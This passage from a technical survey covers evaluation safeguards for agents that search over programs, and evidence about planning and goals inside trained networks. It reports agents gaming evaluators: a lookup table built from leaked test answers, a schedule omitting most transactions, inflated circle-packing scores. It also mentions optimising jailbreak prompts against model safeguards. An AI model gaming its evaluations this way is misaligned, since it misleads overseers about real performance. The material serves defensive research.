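| *VERITAS* | 212 | 202 |

For the whole set, the *VERITAS* search cost $0.77 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $1.36 with GPT-6 Luna, compared with $2.32 and $3.47 for the step-by-step method. Its lead of three theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 could have been due to chance. The program also used the language model's ratings to help decide which theorems to search fully, which cut search costs by 21% to 29%.

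A builder with an exact checker can use the same order, sampling first and then running the search only on problems that sampling didn't solve. The search then can't lose any proof that sampling has already found. To learn whether the search is worth the compute, the builder should also use the same amount of compute to draw more samples and compare the number of problems solved.

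## Protecting the evaluation when an agent searches over programs and experiments

An agent that writes image classifiers has to run them and measure the results, because nothing can certify that a classifier is good the way Lean can certify a proof. The agent then builds new programs on the ones that measured best, so a single wrong measurement can misdirect the rest of the search.

Like some of the research agents compared earlier, the agent in *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) searches a tree of machine-learning programs. It uses UCT to choose which program to extend next. Each program's reward is its result on validation data, scaled between the worst and best results so far, with a small bonus for speed. A program that uses a quarter of its time limit gets about 10% more reward than an equally accurate one that uses all of it.

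The score here is the measured result, and the true value is how well the program does its job on new data. Higher is better for both, unless the measurement is an error or a loss.

### Four ways a measurement can mislead

The simplest way a validation score can mislead an agent is by chance. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs that each classify 80% of cases correctly, and tests each one on its own 1,000 validation examples. The best will score about 83%, an instance of the optimizer's curse. Using different validation examples for each program also makes comparisons less reliable. If one of two programs is right and the other wrong on 5% of examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.7 points when they are tested on the same 1,000 examples, and 1.8 points when they are tested on separate sets of 1,000.

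Very small validation sets are easier to overfit. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a method to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had the results of six models and got back a validation error for each method it tried. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

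Bugs can also produce false scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes one in a program that predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The program stored the correct outcomes as names but configured the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. As a result, the function returned a loss of 0.0, the best possible value, for any predictions. A greedy search would keep this program forever, because no working program could get a lower loss.

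That bug could do damage because the agent reported its own metric. An agent that does this also chooses its validation data, so it can report a better number by picking easier examples. Even when the agent reports every number honestly, two programs tested on different data are hard to compare.

Finally, a program can exploit a fault in the designer's own evaluator. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found a scheduling program that got a record score by leaving out 297 of the 300 transactions it was supposed to schedule. Taking the scoring away from the agent doesn't prevent this, because the fault is in the evaluator itself.

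### Hidden consistent evaluation

AIRA2 is a research agent from Meta that keeps a population of programs and has eight workers, each with its own GPU. Whenever a worker is free, the system gives it one program to improve or two to combine. It picks these parents at random but strongly favours high-ranked programs. In a population of ten, the top program is the parent 45% of the time, so a bug like the one above would quickly spread.

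The system protects its scores with a procedure called hidden consistent evaluation:

1. Before the search, the system splits the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. Every program in every run gets the same split.
2. The workers see the labels of the training data only.
3. When a worker submits a program, the system runs it in a separate container (an isolated computing environment) and calculates the score itself. The worker sees only the score on the search data.
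4. When the search ends, the system chooses a program by its score on the last 10%, which the search never used.

The optimizer's curse still inflates the winner's score on that last 10%, so an honest estimate needs a further test set.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the agent on 30 past Kaggle data-science competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each, using the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro. They measured its percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants it would have beaten on the test data. The standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points.

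| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without hidden consistent evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent attempts on eight GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Between 24 and 72 hours, the agent's rank rose by 4.2 points with the protocol and stayed flat without it. The paper's text reports that the protocol improved the rank by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the averages in its results table imply 15.0 and 19.7.

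The independent attempts used the same protected scores but started from scratch each time. They levelled off early and ended with about the same result as a single-GPU search that built on earlier programs. So over a long run, a reliable score helps much more if the search also uses it to decide what to build on. This advantage may appear only with a lot of computation. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared similar strategies on one GPU for 24 hours. Independent attempts finished 2.7 percentile points behind a search that built on earlier programs, with a 95% interval from 6.6 points behind to 1.4 ahead.

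The protocol's drawbacks are that it withholds a fifth of the labelled data from training and that, in AIRA2, a person had to help prepare the splits for each task.

### Noise or memorisation?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy and inconsistent evaluation caused the decline in test results that earlier studies had found during long searches. Those studies had instead blamed overfitting, in which the search gradually fits its programs to the particular examples in the validation set.

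To test this, they chose the final program by its score on the search data, which the system had been optimising against for up to 72 hours. If the search had overfitted to those data, the chosen program's test results should have got worse over time. Instead, the results kept improving, and choosing by score on the untouched data gave nearly the same outcome.

The result is good evidence that memorisation did little harm with the protocol in place. It is weaker evidence about the earlier decline, because an agent that makes its own splits holds all the labels and could train on them. The protocol also removes several faults at once, including changing splits and bugs in the agents' scoring code. The experiment didn't include a version with fixed splits and visible labels, which would have helped separate these causes.

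The timing is evidence against memorisation as the main cause. Memorisation should build up as the agent reuses the same data, but the protocol's lead was already 16.5 points after three hours, compared with 15.0 after 24 and 19.7 after 72. Bugs and incomparable scores, by contrast, could explain an early lead because they can mislead a search from its first comparison.

Brilliantov and colleagues provide a partial independent test on 29 Kaggle tasks with a different language model, GLM 5.2. They measured the selection gap, the number of percentile points an agent loses by submitting the program with the best validation score instead of the one with the best test score. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the best test score is partly due to luck.

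The gap was 6.8 points after 24 hours for independent attempts, which each designed their own validation, and 1.9 points for one long session by a single agent. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the long session had a smaller gap because it kept reusing the same validation procedure, which made its scores comparable. Nobody hid the labels from that agent, so keeping the validation procedure consistent may matter more than hiding the labels.

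They also tried to reduce the gap for independent attempts, this time with 12 hours per task.

| Change | Selection gap | Percentile of the submitted program | Percentile of the best program available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Strict validation instructions | 3.8 | 63.7 | 67.6 |
| Hidden, fixed validation data | 4.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| Shared starting program and validation plan | 2.0 | 61.2 | 63.3 |

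Hidden data barely changed the gap and did not improve the submitted programs. The shared starting program cut the gap by more than half, but mostly because the best available program was worse. A builder should therefore judge a safeguard by the final test result as well as by the gap.

These findings are compatible with AIRA2's. When attempts are independent, a misleading score can affect only the final choice, but in AIRA2 it also affects which programs the agent develops further. GLM 5.2 may also have made fewer scoring mistakes than the model in AIRA2.

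Careful selection matters less when the candidates are similar. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents that trained other models set aside some of their training tasks for validation. One agent used 56 of these tasks to choose among versions of its model, another used 26, and a third just submitted its last version. The three agents' results were within noise of each other. With 26 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 10 points, so the second agent could have detected only large differences between versions.

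### Why research agents overfit less than expected

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation for the lack of memorisation. Successful strategies in machine learning are usually simple to describe, such as using a standard type of network with a few well-known settings. If the final model depends on the validation data only through a short message, the search could have produced only a limited number of models, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the validation data much better than new data.

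The mathematics is a standard bound. Suppose there are M possible messages, the validation set has n examples, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − δ, the validation loss of every model that could result differs from its true loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, including census records, images and text. An agent based on Claude Opus improved a model step by step, seeing its validation scores but not the validation examples. After each improvement, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, given only this summary and the training data, then tried to reproduce the result. Its result matched or beat the original, within a 5% margin, in 38 of 41 cases.

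In a second experiment, the searching agent saw only whether each new model beat the best one so far. On all eight datasets, it did as well on test data as the agent that saw full scores, or slightly better.

This yes-or-no feedback also gives a useful bound on the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy. With 5,000 validation examples, a limit of 50 attempts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.4 points for the first model. It rises to 4.7 points for the seventh model to set a new best, because about 14 million different sequences of answers could have led to that model. The actual gaps between validation and test accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

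For the 32-token summaries, the bound is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, it allows a difference of about 20 points. A successful reproduction therefore suggests that the strategy is simple but doesn't prove that its score is accurate.

If the explanation is right, a result from memorised data won't be reproducible from the summary. To check this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. They also made memorisation easier on several tasks by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result. Reproduction from a 128-token summary failed in all 38 of these cases and in 6 of the other 64.

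The test may miss subtler overfitting, because these agents were cheating openly, often by training on the validation examples. The agents also got the examples and the aggressive instruction together, so the experiment doesn't show whether visible labels alone would have been enough. The dispute about the earlier decline depends on that question.

The agent in *cua-speedrun* overfitted so badly because it had only six models to validate on. The validation sets in the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 examples. With n = 6, the formula allows a difference of 55 points even for a single method fixed in advance.

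### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Hiding labels doesn't help if the agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, where it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they read the code, they found only 6 of the 11 free of problems. On a set of finance questions, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, including the test answers, and built a lookup table from it. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. Five of the six clean results were on molecules and time series, where the agent trained its models from scratch.

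Chen and colleagues used an automatic tool to scan the logs of all their agent's medal-winning runs and found no rule violations. The tool checks for offences such as using forbidden resources or submitting answers written by hand, so it wouldn't catch a lucky validation split.

Oved and colleagues show how exploits can distort comparisons between search methods. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations each, and calculated what smaller budgets would have produced. The methods' ranking often depended on the budget. In a task about planning data transfers, one method, EvoX, ranked last with one run but first with the best of 40.

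In the scheduling task, the evaluator checks that a schedule doesn't repeat a transaction, but not that every transaction is there.

| Method | Average score of one run | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions in the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |

Of the methods' best programs, only the lowest-scoring one does the whole task. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme exploit, so a study with three runs would have had a 15% chance of including at least one of them. The exploit probably also explains AdaEvolve's lead when each method gets a single run. If both runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, lower than either rival's average.

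Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tried to catch exploits during the search. Their agents wrote programs to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, and the score was the sum of the radii. After each program was scored, a second agent read the code and decided whether it solved the problem or exploited the evaluator. The search could not build on programs it flagged as exploits.

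The results come from two runs of each setting. The second agent flagged 7.8% of the programs by the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as exploits, or 16.6% when that model could also look up past attempts. It flagged none by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. These rates include any honest programs flagged by mistake and leave out exploits the agent missed. Without the second agent's check, the stronger model's programs reached scores above 10 billion.

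It is less clear that the check improved the search, because it did not raise the best score in any of the four comparisons. The paper's text reports better results with the check for the stronger model, but its results table shows the same best score, 2.63599, with and without it. The count also differs, from 29 of 352 programs in the text to 26 of 338 in the table. For the runs without the check, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 afterwards. The check also used part of the token budget, so the agent wrote 338 programs instead of 452.

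A simple geometric limit would have caught the most extreme cases. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of the 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, and any higher score must be false. But a program that reached 2.65 by overlapping its circles slightly would stay under this limit, and catching it would require an exact test for overlaps or someone to read the code.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered both noise and exploits when they used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, to design probes. The probes were small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One run tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe.

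The researchers believe that a large early improvement in validation error came from random seeds that happened to suit the chosen metric. The test results improved less than the validation results suggested. To reduce the noise, they trained each design with several seeds.

The exploit appeared in separate runs, in which AlphaEvolve optimised a prompt for writing attacks on the model's safeguards. Some of the attacks were so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack. Kramár and colleagues changed the rule to count missing responses as failures. They found such surprises common, and recommend starting with short runs and tracking metrics that the search doesn't optimise.

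### The order in which to add safeguards

The first three steps come before any search, because everything later depends on the scores they protect.

1. Take the scoring away from the agent. A separate program should calculate every score on the same fixed data, with labels the agent can't read. If public copies of the test answers exist, block access to them too.
2. Try to fool the evaluator. Give it an empty answer, a partial answer, a constant guess and a program that crashes, and make sure each one scores badly. Where possible, work out the best score that anyone could achieve, and reject anything above it.
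3. Measure the noise. Run the starting program about ten times with different random seeds. If its score varies by a point from run to run, a half-point gain in a single run means little, and the builder needs repeated runs or more validation data.
4. Set aside data for the final choice, and a test set to use once. If labelled data are scarce, the separate set for the final choice is the first thing to give up, since it made little difference in AIRA2. The test set should stay.
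5. Run a short search and read the best programs. Compare their scores with measures the search didn't optimise, fix what turns up, and only then lengthen the run.
6. During long runs, have a second agent review each program that sets a new best score. This uses far fewer tokens than reviewing every program, although an exploit with a modest score can still slip into the population.
7. Before relying on the winner, have a fresh agent rebuild it from a short description and the training data. If the gain disappears, the description may have left out an important detail, so the builder should test the original program on new data before rejecting it.

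## Looking for the score inside a network that has learned to plan

In every case so far, the builder could read the score the agent plans with. But some networks learn to plan even though nobody wrote a search program or a score for them. When such an agent fails, the builder first has to find out whether it plans at all, and then what makes it choose one plan over another.

### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

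In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies examine a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one move to the next. The network has no built-in model of the game. It learned only from rewards of 10 points for solving a puzzle, 1 for putting a box on a target and −0.1 for each step. Its internal state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

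Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested in three steps whether such a network plans:

1. **Read the plan.** They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the numbers at a square which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another probe predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board.
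2. **Watch the plan form.** The predicted moves joined up into routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network sometimes dropped a blocked route and built a longer one.
3. **Change the plan.** They edited the internal state to erase a short route and suggest the start of a longer one, then checked whether the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route.

The last step is necessary because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Edits to the last layer redirected the agent's own route 98.8% of the time and a box's route 80.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size. The researchers used easy puzzles that they had designed to have two clear routes.

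In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder, standard puzzles. Their edits changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Edits seemed less likely to work when the new push would obviously ruin the puzzle. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes.

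Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, although pausing for more than 16 steps lowered it slightly. During the pause, the plans that the probe read became longer and more accurate. The agent had also learned to gain time by walking in circles before it touched a box. The six-step pause removed about 75% of these circles.

### How one plan beats another

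The 2024 study found no separate value for each competing plan. The network does have a value function, but it gives one number for the whole position. A probe that read the whole board could reproduce that number almost perfectly, though it may just have counted the squares on the planned route, since each step lowers the score by 0.1. Probes on single squares did worse, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were detecting the values of different plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best.

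A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found a simpler kind of ranking. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means the network plans to push a box right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

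The network's weights extend a route one square at a time. Walls produce negative activation, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it. If two routes would push a box off the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other and the one with the stronger activation wins. The activation therefore works as a score in which higher is better.

This score doesn't measure reward. A longer route takes more steps and so earns less reward, but its activation is no weaker. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first. To separate a route's length from how soon it connects, the researchers gave the network two half-built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, that each needed two more squares. The network chose the longer one, although its six extra pushes reduced the reward by 0.6. When the long route needed three more squares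 and the short one needed two, it chose the short one. The researchers tried this on only one puzzle.

The activation also fades as a route grows, so the network gets stuck on large boards. It trained on 10 × 10 boards and fails on zigzag puzzles larger than 15 × 15, however long it pauses. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. Increasing the weights further can trap the plan in a loop, as the paper's appendix shows for a factor of 1.4. The main text says a factor of 1.4 solved a 40 × 40 puzzle, but the appendix says the factor was 1.2.

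### A chess network that discards the right move

Finding a planning process inside a network doesn't prove that the process decides what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. They worked out which move each of its 15 layers would choose, and collected 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the right move but the final output didn't. In these puzzles, the network still represented the future moves of the winning line, but its last layers favoured safe play and often replaced a sacrifice with a quiet move. Weakening this preference recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

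Leela's network also has a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. A builder who treated the value output as the score behind the network's choices would therefore mispredict which move it chose. But using the value output to choose between the two moves would correct nearly all of the network's mistakes in these puzzles.

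### Search trees in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, so a researcher can read which moves they considered. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this written search determines the move a model chooses. The game was four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, where players can put a piece on any empty square. The researchers collected 9,696 complete reasoning texts from 14 models and used GPT-5 to turn each into a tree of moves and replies.

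They then compared four rules for predicting the model's move from its tree. All four use the same formula, h, which estimates how good a position is for the model by counting features such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces. Higher scores are better. Suppose the text covers moves X and Y but not a third legal move, Z. X scores 5, but the opponent's best reply lowers that to 1. Y scores 3, and the best reply lowers that to 2. Z scores 6.

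| Rule | Value of a move | Favoured move |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | Minimax over everything in the written tree | Y |
| Myopic | h immediately after the move | X |
| Discount | A mixture, with weight γ on the deeper values | X if γ is below 2/3, Y if it is above |
| No tree | h immediately after the move, for every legal move | Z |

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. The rules that used the tree also beat the no-tree rule, so the list of moves in the text helps predict the choice.

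These fits depend on the researchers' formula. If h misjudges positions deep in the tree, the full-tree rule will fit poorly even for a model that uses its lookahead. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again.

| Text deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
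| The same, but keeping paragraphs about the move's immediate effects | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping the deeper analysis | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The deeper analysis made almost no difference once the shallow paragraphs were back. Looking further ahead may still have mattered, because a paragraph about a move's immediate effects might state a verdict that the model reached that way. The study also covers only one game and leaves out models that show only summaries of their reasoning, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

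Models that considered more first moves won more often, but after controlling for the number of first moves, searching deeper didn't predict more wins. A long written search therefore may not improve the decision. A builder can test this directly by deleting the deeper parts of the search and rerunning the model.

### An accurate score for the wrong goal

A network can also rank its options well for a goal that the designer didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past it to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a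 different goal. The reward was correct, unlike the faulty evaluators in the previous section.

The six-state map shows how this differs from misjudging the distance to the right goal. The faulty heuristic still gives G the best value, so a long enough search ends there. Suppose instead that the goal was always at B in training and the network learned the distance to B. Its values would be 0 at B, 1 at A, 2 at S and 5 at G. Every value would be the correct distance to the wrong goal, so even an exhaustive search would return B.

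A researcher can tell the two apart only by separating the goals and seeing which one the agent follows. The success rate alone can be misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably got most of these coins because they were on its path.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the output of the agent's value function at different points in a level, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference anywhere. If the network had only been misjudging the distance to the coin, a nearby coin should still have raised the value.

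They then made the end wall passable. The value function was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Its policy had learned "move right", while its value function had learned something closer to "reach the wall". As in the chess network, the value output did not show what the agent would do.

The two goals don't have to coincide perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests. When it was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

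The fix is to train on cases where the goals require different actions. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

If such cases are very rare, ordinary training may not teach the agent to handle them. Suppose the coin is away from the end in only one level in a thousand. An agent that ignores the coin then loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, but it may lose the whole reward on that level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes minimising the agent's largest expected loss compared with the best possible policy. The paper proves that a policy that achieves this minimum can't misgeneralise in this way. In its tests, training methods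 based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, but they didn't always find such a policy.

### Whether the network has an objective

An agent with a goal should rank many options consistently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects. They gave each object one score per agent, so that

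$$P(\text{A rather than B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. Goals from the first stage of training still influenced agents that had later trained on a different goal.

These agents generally followed shape more than colour. But one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained on yellow lines, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A builder therefore can't assume which feature an agent will follow.

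An agent's choices can follow a consistent ranking without a stored objective. An agent that simply turns towards crosses, for example, would choose consistently without comparing any outcomes. Langosco and colleagues write that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself runs an optimisation process. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent acts optimally.

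The Sokoban network is stronger evidence because researchers have traced how it forms and selects plans. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues called it a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. They found similar planning channels and weights in four more networks of the same design.

There is good evidence that the network's plans guide its behaviour, but weaker evidence that it has an objective, because its preference for short routes comes from how fast plans grow and not from an estimate of each route's length. The researchers also can't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan wins. Their edits changed the network's plans but not its goal. A more direct test would change what the network treats as a target and check whether it then plans competently for the new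 one.
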